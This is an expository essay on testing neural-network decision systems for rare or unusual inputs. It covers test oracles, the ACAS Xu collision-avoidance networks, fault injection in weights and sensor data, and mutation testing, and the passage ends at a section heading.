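# Testing learned decision systems for behaviour on rare or unusual inputs

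## Why rare inputs are harder to test in learned systems than in written code

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. It runs in aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, reactor shutdown systems and missile guidance. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites commercial jets as an example of how well such engineering can work, where at the 2022 fatality rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

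Everyday use soon exposes mistakes on ordinary inputs, but rare inputs need deliberate testing. Engineers have three classical ways of doing this: fault injection (planting faults in a running system), mutation testing (making small changes to the code to see whether the tests detect them) and stress testing (running the system under extreme or hostile conditions). They devised these methods for programs that people write and can read. A neural network trained to make decisions has no such written rules, so some of these methods may no longer give evidence about how it behaves.

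### Faults, failures and the test oracle

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes several things that people call a "bug" in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the event in which the service the system delivers to the outside stops being correct. Many errors never lead to a failure, and a fault is dormant while it produces no error.

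*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates dormancy with a small program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. The faulty branch is present from the start, but a tester drawing 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of activating it on each draw.

Avižienis and colleagues also say that a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do. Learned systems are especially prone to the second kind of failure.

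To recognise a failure, a tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the response to a test input is right. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle only has to check that the output equals the square of the input. Few real systems have such a simple oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts oracles by their origin. Some come from a formal specification, and others from related material such as an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles catch only obvious failures such as crashes, and where nothing else exists, a person has to check the output. The paper treats an oracle as a partial function, meaning that it may give no verdict on some tests. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Implicit oracles catch few errors in neural networks,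 because a wrong steering angle is still a well-formed number and doesn't cause a crash in the program.

### Learned decision systems

In a learned decision system the choices come from a model trained on data or by trial and error. The model is usually a neural network, built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A layer with input x then computes

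h = max(0, Wx + b),

where W and b hold the numbers that training sets.

Those numbers start out random. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. In supervised learning, the examples include the desired outputs. Reinforcement learning, where no single step has a known right answer, instead uses a reward that reflects how well a whole sequence of choices turned out. In a decision system, the trained model acts as a policy, which maps what the system observes to the action it takes.

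Many automated decision systems don't raise the difficulties described below. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets aside AI built from hand-written rules as "just software" for testing purposes. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, make a similar point about anti-lock brakes, which pump when a sensor reading crosses a threshold and have so few inputs that the usual tests work.

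### A collision-avoidance adviser in two forms

One aircraft collision avoidance system is unusually useful for comparing test methods because it exists both as an explicit table and as neural networks trained to imitate that table. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, which recommends a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, recommends climbs and descents and is intended to replace TCAS II. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, adds horizontal turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which takes seven inputs. "Ownship" means the aircraft carrying the system, and "intruder" means the other aircraft.

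| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | Speed of ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
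| a_prev | Previous advisory | degrees per second |

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3.0 degrees per second). The previous advisory is one of the inputs so that the advice stays consistent from one moment to the next.

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each outcome has a cost. From this model a computer calculates in advance a score Q(s, a) for every advisory a in every state s on a grid. In flight the system looks up the state and issues the advisory with the best score:

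a*(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a).

The drawback of a table is its size. Julian and colleagues worked with a grid of 120 million points and five scores at each, which takes more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers had shrunk the original table by a factor of 180. They estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit older certified avionics, so they trained a network to output the five scores. The network needed 2.4 megabytes.

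The version most common in research uses 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and each handling one combination of τ and previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to compress the table's advisories exactly, using a data structure that merges repeated patterns of decisions. The networks are therefore no longer the only way to save the space, but they remain a very good test subject.

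Neural networks trained on the lookup tables of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X have a test oracle, because a tester can look up the correct advisory for any state on the table's grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the tables of two simplified open-source versions, HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical), as the formal ground truth for its networks. Hardly any other learned system has such an oracle.

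Even with this oracle, a disagreement between the network and the table shows only that the network failed to imitate the table, which may or may not endanger the aircraft. In simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smoothed out jumps between neighbouring grid points.

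### Four kinds of difficult input

Some inputs are valid, meaning the designers intended the system to handle them, but rarely occur. Pei and colleagues cite a Tesla that crashed into a trailer while on autopilot. The trailer was white against a brightly lit sky and rode unusually high, and the system failed to recognise it as an obstacle.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on. The National Academies committee describes racing drones, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew them. Whether an input is out-of-distribution or merely rare depends on what training data the developers collected, so the same white trailer can be either.

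A defect in a sensor, a data link or another program can also corrupt inputs before they reach the system. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a project that fed invalid values to autonomous vehicle software and found failures when, for example, the time in the data ran backwards.

Finally, an adversary may choose the input. Koopman and Wagner reproduce a well-known picture of a bus that a network classifies correctly, next to an altered copy that it does not classify as a bus. The alteration is invisible unless magnified.

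These kinds of input call for different evidence. It makes sense, at least in principle, to ask how often a white trailer crosses a bright sky, because the frequency affects the risk. How often an adversarial picture would occur by chance is irrelevant, because an attacker will supply it on purpose. For a reading with a backwards clock, the right response may be to reject the data instead of acting on it. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists faulty data and gradual drift away from the training data separately from attacks. The frequencies of rare but valid cases are often missing too. Sparrow and colleagues expect the relevant sampling distributions for autonomous systems to be unknown even when there is no adversary.

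### What conventional testing relies on

Conventional testing depends on a specification of correct behaviour, code structure that tests can cover, and similar behaviour on similar inputs. A neural network weakens each of these in a different way.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires that engineers be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. Training breaks this traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The National Academies committee says that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Koopman and Wagner call the training data "de facto requirements" and ask what happens when a moderately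 rare case is missing from it. The examples fix the right answer only for the cases they contain, so if nobody collected a case, the tester has no written requirement to check the network against.

Including the rare case in the data helps less than one might hope, because training usually minimises an average. If a class of rare cases makes up a fraction p of the examples, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare.

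If one input in a thousand is rare, a change to the weights that lowers the average loss on common cases by 0.002 lowers the overall average even if the average loss on rare cases rises by 1. The National Academies committee makes a similar point when it finds that learned components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It compares the best image classifier it knew of, which was correct on 97.0% of a standard test set, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly demand. The classifier's error rate is about thirty million times higher.

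Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 collision-avoidance networks with the tables, point by point, and found such errors more often where the table called for a turn. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 99% of states where its advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning no action was needed, but on only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. They attribute the difference to geometry, as the no-action states form large, uniform regions, while the states that need a manoeuvre lie in narrow, intricate ones.

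The shortfall comes partly from the training method. Julian and colleagues found that an ordinary squared-error loss preserved only 72–74% of the turning advisories. A loss that penalised mistakes more heavily when they were likely to change the chosen advisory raised this to 90–94%. They tested a different network against a table of a different size, so their figures do not contradict those of Boniol and colleagues. The weakness would not have been visible in an overall accuracy score, because clear-of-conflict states dominate that score.

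Testers of ordinary programs can use the code's structure to find what they have missed. They measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests have run. In the 0xdeadbeef program, a coverage tool would flag the faulty branch as never executed. The tester could then read the condition and supply the number, rather than rely on a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it at random.

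The code that runs a neural network doesn't show which rare inputs need testing, because it performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tried, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead, where a test "covers" a neuron if it drives the neuron's output above a threshold. Many refinements followed, and it is still uncertain how useful a high score on any of them is. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) re-examines one called NLC, which its developers had presented as the only criterion to satisfy all eight of their design requirements, and concludes that it is not a coverage criterion. NLC's values have no upper bound,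 so there is no fixed list of things to cover and no point at which a tester has finished. I think a deeper problem with any such count is that neurons have no assigned purpose, unlike the branches a programmer writes.

Testers cannot try every input, so they usually test a spread of points and assume that the system behaves similarly between them. This mostly works for physical machines. The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft, whose performance envelope can be described by altitude, cruising speed and weather. Inside the envelope, performance changes smoothly and rather slowly. The exceptions are well understood. Testers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near Mach 1, so they test that region more closely.

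Small changes in the input to a learned model can produce sudden large changes in its output, and in most cases no theory predicts where these will occur. The Department warns that the boundaries of acceptable performance may "occur intermittently throughout the parameter space of interest" instead of lying at its edges.

Designed experiments, a standard tool in military and industrial testing, are less reliable for learned systems. In a designed experiment, statisticians choose a limited set of test conditions, measure the response at each, and interpolate between them. They assume that the response is continuous and that the variation at the tested points bounds the interpolation error. The Department concludes that, for systems that use machine learning, such methods "tend to overestimate the predictability" of behaviour and miss the worst cases. It recommends measuring average and worst-case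 performance separately and searching for failures between the planned test points. Tests are also hard to repeat, because a field team may be unable to reproduce the model's earlier inputs exactly.

The guidebook is consensus guidance and reports no experiment on this point, but other experiments support it. Pei and colleagues gave a self-driving network an image of a road, and it correctly steered left. When they gave it a slightly darker version of the same image, it steered right, towards the guardrail. Their software searched for such pairs of images, so the result shows that they exist but not how common they are.

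The scores from a ReLU collision-avoidance network vary continuously with the inputs, but the network issues the advisory with the best score, so the advisory switches abruptly where two scores cross. Let m be the gap between the table's best and second-best scores in some state. If the network's error on every score is less than m/2, the advisory cannot change. Larger errors can change it, and Julian and colleagues note that the gap is small for many states, so a network can reproduce the scores closely and still recommend a different turn.

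Written code can also change behaviour abruptly, and the change in the 0xdeadbeef program is as abrupt as any in a neural network. But in written code, the change happens at a branch that a tester can find by reading the code.

Testing every point on the grid does not entirely remove the problem. Christensen and colleagues did this for their simplified systems, checking 53,792 states for each of the 40 HCAS networks and about 4 million for each of the nine VCAS networks. They stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong, so the combined system matches the table at every grid point. But an aircraft in flight will almost never be exactly at a grid point, so the advisories between the points remain unchecked unless the system first rounds its measurements to the grid.

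## Fault injection in software, neural networks and sensors

Fault injection depends less than the other classical methods on being able to read a system's rules. The tester deliberately introduces a fault into the hardware, the software or the incoming data. The tester therefore knows what went wrong, and a run without the fault shows how the system would otherwise have behaved. Engineers first used the method on computers built to survive breakdowns. The protective mechanisms in these computers do almost nothing until a component fails, so ordinary tests hardly exercise them.

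### The steps of a campaign

In 1990, a group at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse set out the method in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injecting physical faults into a prototype of the system. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) then described a campaign in terms of four sets, known by their initials as FARM. The right-hand column below shows the four sets for an imaginary campaign on the collision-avoidance networks.

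| Set | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F, faults | What the tester will break | One flipped bit in any stored weight |
| A, activation | The workload that runs while the fault is present | 10,000 simulated encounters |
| R, readouts | What the tester records | Each advisory, and any alarm |
| M, measures | What the tester calculates from the records | Share of flips that changed an advisory without an alarm |

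The campaign begins with a run without faults, often called the golden run. The tester then picks one fault and one workload, injects the fault, runs the workload, and compares the readouts with those of the golden run. Before the next experiment, the tester restores the system to its original state, because damage from one fault would distort the result of the next.

The workload matters as much as the fault, because a flipped bit in memory stays dormant until the program reads it. Testers record how long the fault stays dormant and the latency, which is the time from the error to its detection. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both faults and workloads at random from the distributions expected in service, to avoid biased estimates. This advice applies when testers want to forecast how well the protective mechanisms will work. If they only want to find defects in those mechanisms,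 they can choose whichever faults seem most likely to expose them.

### Outcomes and coverage

A fault is masked if the output is the same as in the golden run, and detected if the system signals the error or switches to a backup. A wrong output with no sign of trouble is called silent data corruption. The program may also crash or hang (keep running without producing anything). Crashes and hangs are disruptive, but a simple timer can catch them by checking for a regular signal from the program. Silent errors are usually more dangerous because the rest of the system goes on using the wrong output.

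Suppose a tester injects 1,000 faults, of which 600 are masked, 380 detected and 20 silent. The detection coverage of the faults that had an effect is

380 / (380 + 20) = 95%.

The calculation excludes masked faults because they gave the detector nothing to detect. Including them would give 98%, the share of all faults that caused no silent failure. That figure is correct for the system as a whole but overstates the detector's performance. With 400 effective faults, the sampling error on the 95% is about two percentage points either way.

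When the aim is to measure how well a system handles errors, Arlat and colleagues exclude experiments in which the fault never produced an error. They also describe errors that seem to disappear without being detected. These are hard to diagnose because another mechanism may have removed the error, or it may still be hidden in the system when the experiment ends.

Detection also has to come in time. Arlat and colleagues define a coverage function C(t), the probability that the system has responded as it should within time t of the fault. They estimate it as

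C(t) ≈ N(t) / n,

where n is the number of experiments and N(t) the number in which the response came by time t. Every experiment has to stop at some point, and any response that would have come later counts as missing, so the estimate errs on the pessimistic side.

Coverage, C, is a probability conditional on a fault occurring, so it does not measure how often faults occur. If q is the probability that an effective fault occurs during a mission, and the main danger is mishandling the first one, the probability of failure is roughly q(1 − C). With q = 0.001 and C = 0.95, that is 5 in 100,000. Fault injection can be used to estimate C, but estimating q requires records of how often components break.

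Arlat and colleagues applied the method to Delta-4, a European distributed computer architecture. Its designers had assumed that a failing computer would stop sending results instead of sending wrong ones. The researchers tested this assumption by physically injecting faults into a prototype, and their findings influenced the last phases of the design.

### Exceptional values at a program's interface

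A program can also fail because another program passes it a bad value. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, mention the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's flight conditions. They built Ballista, a tool to look for such weaknesses in operating systems.

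Ballista tests one function call at a time with combinations of normal and exceptional values. It saves work mainly by using test values prepared for each data type instead of each function. The values for an integer include 0, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold, and those for a file include one that was deleted after being opened. The function `read` takes a file, a buffer and a length, for which Ballista had 13, 15 and 16 values, so it tested all 3,120 combinations. Twenty data types were enough to test 233 functions of POSIX, a standard interface for Unix-like systems.

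Ballista mixes valid values with exceptional ones because testing only exceptional values can miss failures. On several systems, for example, a write of length zero returns normally whatever the other values are, so a tester who used only exceptional lengths would never discover that an invalid buffer crashes the call.

Kropp and colleagues tested only whether a call crashed or hung, so they did not need a specification for each function. On each of the ten operating systems they tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least once. The average share of failing tests per function ranged from 9.99% on AIX to 22.69% on QNX. On three systems, a single function could crash the whole machine. These percentages depend on the mix of test values and do not predict how often the systems would fail in normal use. Kropp and colleagues say they never intended them to.

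The tool could not find silent failures, where a function accepts a bad value and reports success. Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, extended the work to 15 systems and counted these failures. Between 6% and 19% of tests with exceptional values produced no indication of error. Between 18% and 33% ended the call abnormally, and single calls crashed five of the systems completely. Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000), in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, ran over two million similar tests on six versions of Windows.

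Ballista's method of generating tests would work on the inputs of a neural network, which also have known types and ranges. Its oracle would be of little use there, because most of a network's failures occur without a crash or an error report.

### Asking what would happen if a component misbehaved

Most programs contain mistakes that nobody has found, and testers cannot inject a mistake they do not know about. In *A "Crystal Ball" for Software Liability*, Voas, McGraw and colleagues therefore simulate the effects of faults instead of the faults themselves. They add code that overwrites a variable or reverses a decision while the program runs, then check whether the final output is still acceptable. This shows what would happen if that calculation went wrong, whatever the cause. Mutation testing, by contrast, changes the program's own statements.

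If a tester corrupts a sensor reading in 1,000 runs and gets 5 unacceptable outputs, the program's sensitivity to that sensor is 0.5%. Voas and colleagues call this a relative measure of risk. It does not mean that 0.5% of runs in service will do harm. To estimate the absolute risk, the tester would also need to know how often the sensor fails and how closely the injected values resemble its real failures.

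Voas and colleagues report that random corruption worked well on the Advanced Automated Train Control system, where the developer, Hughes, corrected weaknesses in the code that no other safety method had revealed. They also suggest that a modest sample might be enough, because different wrong values at the same point in a program often follow the same path through the code and so spread in similar ways. They admit that they did not yet have results to confirm this for the worst case. The assumption is a poor one for a neural network's weights, where the size of the error makes an enormous difference.

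Voas and colleagues also recommend injecting faults during a program's infrequent operating modes. A program spends most of its time in a few common modes, so a tester who injects faults only during typical use will miss combinations of a fault and an unusual situation. Voas, Charron and colleagues built an automated environment that combined fault injection with "ultrarare inputs" and applied it in four case studies (*Predicting how badly "good" software can behave*, 1997). Voas used a related technique to study how information passes between off-the-shelf components whose code the tester cannot see (*Error propagation analysis for COTS systems*, 1997).

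### What the automotive standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest demands at D. According to *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018), a white paper from Hitex, which sells test tools, part 6 of the standard lists fault injection as a method for testing software units, recommended for levels A to C and highly recommended for D. The test should show whether a unit, which may be a single function, can cope with an external fault. In *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* (2013), Pintard, Fabre and colleagues wanted to use the method earlier, while engineers are still designing the system.

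ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a neural network can produce a dangerous output without any malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles and covers both problems, including hardware errors, development mistakes and models whose outputs are not good enough. Fault injection is well suited to testing the effects of hardware errors, but it is much less useful for finding unusual scenes that a correctly functioning model misjudges.

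### One flipped bit in a network

A common format for a network's weights is the 32-bit floating-point number, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction f. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f).

The 32-bit floating-point format stores 0.5 with an exponent field of 126 and a fraction field of zero. Cosmic radiation or a worn-out memory cell can flip any of the 32 bits, and the effect varies greatly depending on which bit flips.

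| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The last of these flips changes the weight by only about 6 × 10^−8, too little to matter in almost any network. The most dangerous bit to flip is the top exponent bit, which is zero in every weight between −2 and 2. Flipping it sets it to one and multiplies most such weights by 2^128.

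Even a bit flip that changes a weight to 10^38 may have no effect. The network multiplies the weight by an input, so if that input comes from a ReLU neuron that outputs zero, the product is also zero. If the product is hugely negative, the next ReLU outputs zero, which may or may not affect the final answer. If the product is positive, the neuron's output can be far larger than any other in its layer. The result therefore depends on the image or encounter the network is processing, as well as on which bit flipped.

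In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) review an experiment, first published in 2019, that measured how permanent faults in the weights affected a small network that reads handwritten digits and a version of YOLO, which finds objects in photographs. Each fault held one bit of one weight at 0 or at 1. A fault counted as masked if the result was identical to that of the intact network, and as safe if the network's confidence in its top answer changed by less than 5%. For the digit network, a fault was unsafe if the confidence changed by more than that or a different digit became the top answer. For YOLO, unsafe faults included those that changed the number of objects found, changed their labels, or shifted the position of the main object by more than 5%.

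One layer of YOLO alone had about 302 million possible faults, so they tested a random sample. For N possible faults, a margin of error e and an assumed failure probability p, the required sample is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))),

where t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With e = 0.01 and the cautious assumption p = 0.5, n approaches 9,604 however large the layer is. Ruospo and colleagues injected between about 7,100 and 9,604 faults per layer.

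Every unsafe fault they found affected an exponent bit. Faults in the sign or the fraction were masked or safe. In the digit network, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the early, convolutional layers, which extract simple features, than in the later ones. YOLO showed no such general pattern, although its first layer was the most vulnerable. One photograph of several horses was unusually sensitive to faults, some of which made the network detect a single sheep.

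Their percentages make the network look more robust than an experiment that flips every chosen bit would. For every bit, the list contained one fault that held it at 0 and one that held it at 1. One of the two always matches the value already there, so half of the listed faults could not change anything. The 1% margin also covers only the choice of faults, not the choice of images, which were a very small sample of 37 digits and seven photographs. Since the effect of a fault depends on the image, seven photographs provide very little evidence about rare scenes.

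Ruospo and colleagues describe the lack of generality as a major problem, because engineers have to analyse each network separately and updating the weights may change the result. The importance of exponent bits is more general because it follows from the number format, but it doesn't apply to weights stored as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Memory with error-correcting codes repairs most single flips, but Ruospo and colleagues point out that it uses extra power and circuitry, and that radiation tests have produced multiple errors that such codes cannot handle.

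### Choosing faults for a driving system

A fault that changes a network's output may not change what the vehicle does. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two complete driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0. Both combine neural networks for perception with other software that merges the sensor data, plans a path and smooths the commands to the car.

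The first experiment corrupted the results of randomly chosen instructions on the graphics processor running DriveAV, 2,400 times over three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a command to the car, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None of the faults led to a safety hazard. Earlier studies of perception networks on their own had reported silent corruption in as many as 20% of cases.

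Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the rest of the system. It recalculates its decisions many times a second, so a momentary error has little time to reach the wheels. Several sensors detect the same object, and the software that smooths the commands also smooths out brief errors. In one test, the researchers held the throttle at a wrong value for 30 frames, and the car sped up and then braked to compensate. In another, they held it at maximum for 30 frames at a moment that left the car too little time to stop.

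Timing clearly mattered, so they looked for a way to pick the right moment. They defined a safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. A critical fault f is one that turns a safe situation into an unsafe one:

δ > 0 without the fault, and δ ≤ 0 with it.

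Simulating every fault to find the critical ones would take too long, so Jha and colleagues predicted the faults' effects with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. The arrows in theirs followed the driving system's architecture, from the perceived world through the planned commands to the car's motion, over three successive moments. They trained the network on simulated runs with and without random faults.

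To choose faults, the program went through a recorded golden run frame by frame. For each of 41 types of fault, such as a throttle command at its maximum or an obstacle that disappears, it set the affected variable to the faulty value and cut the arrows leading into that variable, since its usual causes no longer determined its value. The program then predicted the car's speed, position and heading one step later and calculated the new stopping distance. It ran full simulations only for faults with a predicted δ of zero or less.

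In one of their examples, a car is accelerating on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane, and the safety potential falls from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, even full braking cannot prevent a crash. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done no harm.

Jha and colleagues ran this method on three urban scenarios with Apollo. Each scenario had 2,400 frames with 41 possible faults per frame, or 98,400 candidate faults. The Bayesian network selected 561 faults in total, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. Nearly all of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. By contrast, Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

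The comparison with random injection is weaker than it looks, because the 5,000 random injections, which found no hazards, were not drawn from the 295,200 candidates available to the Bayesian method. Nearly half were the faults in the graphics processor, which are generally much milder than forcing a command to its maximum, and they ran on NVIDIA's system rather than Baidu's. If 460 of the candidates were hazardous, 5,000 random draws from that list would produce about eight hazards on average, or one in every 640 runs. The Bayesian method's rate was four in five, roughly 500 times higher. That advantage would shrink if the model missed many hazardous faults, but nobody simulated the candidates it rejected, so the number missed is unknown.

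Their claim of a 3,690-fold speed-up needs a similar correction. They divide 615 days of exhaustive simulation by the 4 hours it took to select the faults, leaving out the 54 hours needed to simulate them. Including those hours reduces the speed-up to about 250-fold. On the other hand, the 615 days cover only one scenario, while the selected faults came from three.

The more lasting result may be that all the selected faults fell in just 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when a pedestrian first appeared, when the car began to brake, or in a bend without another car to follow. One scenario had none, because all the other traffic was in another lane. The scenarios were everyday driving, and a fault was dangerous in only about 1% of the frames. This fits Voas and colleagues' advice to combine faults with infrequent situations, since a tester who injects faults at random moments will spend nearly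 all the time on frames where the system can recover.

### Faults in sensor data

For a learned decision system, the input path is probably the easiest place to inject faults. The tester needs no access to the weights and can describe the fault in physical terms. If x(t) is the true reading at time t and x′(t) the one that reaches the system, the usual faults are:

- frozen: x′(t) = x(t₀) for all t after t₀
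- delayed: x′(t) = x(t − d)
- noisy: x′(t) = x(t) + a random error
- missing: no value arrives, and the software must put something in its place

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) lists failures of cameras and other sensors among the faults to expect in these vehicles, and describes distorting sensor input as one way to test for them. Yu and colleagues trace delays and losses to congested or damaged networks. They also describe JENGA, a framework that inserts missing values, outliers and noise into data to see how a model's predictions change. Other tools they describe simulate sudden or gradual drift in the data.

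Delayed sensor readings are hard to detect because every value looks normal. If two aircraft are flying towards each other at 600 feet per second each, a distance reading that arrives two seconds late is 2,400 feet too large, but it is still an ordinary distance. The collision-avoidance network will give the advisory that suits an intruder farther away, and nothing in that single set of inputs would reveal the mistake.

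The lookup table lets the tester determine whether a wrong advisory came from the delayed data or from the network, whereas without a table the tester would see only that the behaviour got worse. The tester looks up the correct advisory for the true state and for the delayed one. If these differ, even a perfect copy of the table would have given the wrong advice, and the fix is to improve the sensor or add a check on its data. If they agree and the network's advisory is different, the delay has exposed an error in the network.

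Missing data is a different problem, because the network expects a number for every input. If the software substitutes zero for a missing distance, the collision-avoidance network scores the advisories as if the two aircraft were in the same place. Some programs pass on NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result. Checking whether one value is higher than another always gives false if either is NaN. Suppose the NaN reaches all five scores, and the program starts with the first advisory and switches whenever it finds a higher score. It will never switch, so if "clear of conflict" is first in the list, the pilot or autopilot will receive that advisory. A Ballista-style test would pass the program because it doesn't crash.

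The effect of a fault also depends on where it enters the processing path. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, the Bayesian method never selected faults that corrupted only the camera's classification of objects, which other sensors could correct. But 15% of the critical faults it selected changed an obstacle's class after the software had merged the sensor data, when other sensors could no longer correct the error. Tests that disturb only one camera may therefore overstate the system's safety. A fault that affects several sensors at once, such as an error in a shared clock, would also bypass this correction.

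### How good is the list of faults?

Tests that inject hardware and sensor faults transfer well to neural networks because a tester can define the faults without specifying what the network should do. A bit flips or a camera freezes in the same way whether the software is written or learned. The golden run also provides a partial oracle. Any difference from it must come from the fault, but the golden run may itself be wrong. If an intact network fails to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, and the faulty one also fails, the fault is counted as masked.

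Every fault-injection campaign depends on its list of faults, which is hard to justify because even reasonable choices leave out faults that could occur. Jha and colleagues did not inject faults into memory because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect it. Ruospo and colleagues did study memory faults, because cheap devices may lack that protection. When Jha and colleagues corrupted values with no fixed limits, such as speed, they only doubled or halved them, because the driving system might have detected anything more extreme as an error.

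Software bugs are the hardest faults to imitate. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2018) studied the wrong data that real bugs pass from one component to another, and found that the errors testers usually inject do not imitate it accurately. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories on AI systems, and likewise found discrepancies between the faults that injection tools can simulate and the failures that happen in practice. They recommend using reports of past incidents to decide which faults to inject. This should help testers choose faults for known kinds of failure, but a new system has few past incidents, and these may not include the rarest failures.

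Voas and colleagues warn against reading too much into a good result, because it shows only that the software is "resilient to those anomalies tried". They consider injection most useful when the software fails, since a single unacceptable output shows that a weakness exists.

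## Mutation testing of code and of neural networks

Fault injection shows how a system copes when part of it goes wrong. Mutation testing also uses planted faults, but to find out whether the tests are good enough. A tool makes one small change to a program, and the tester runs the existing tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests would probably have missed a real mistake of the same kind.

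### One changed line of code

Suppose a program contains the line

brake if distance < 30

and a mutation tool changes it to

brake if distance <= 30.

The original and the mutant differ only at exactly 30 metres, where the mutant brakes and the original does not. A test suite that tries thousands of distances but never 30 will let the mutant survive. To kill it, the tester has to write a test at exactly 30 and decide what the car ought to do there, and may then find that the original line was wrong.

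The rules for making such changes are called mutation operators. One operator might swap comparison signs, and another might delete statements. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score of a test suite is

score = mutants killed / (mutants generated − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant always gives the same output as the original, so no test can kill it. If the program above measures distance in whole metres, changing "< 30" to "<= 29" produces an equivalent mutant. If 20 of 200 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 153 of the others, the score is 153/180, or 85%. Panichella and Liem (2021) point out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. In practice, testers inspect the surviving mutants by hand or use approximations.

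### Why small changes might stand in for real bugs

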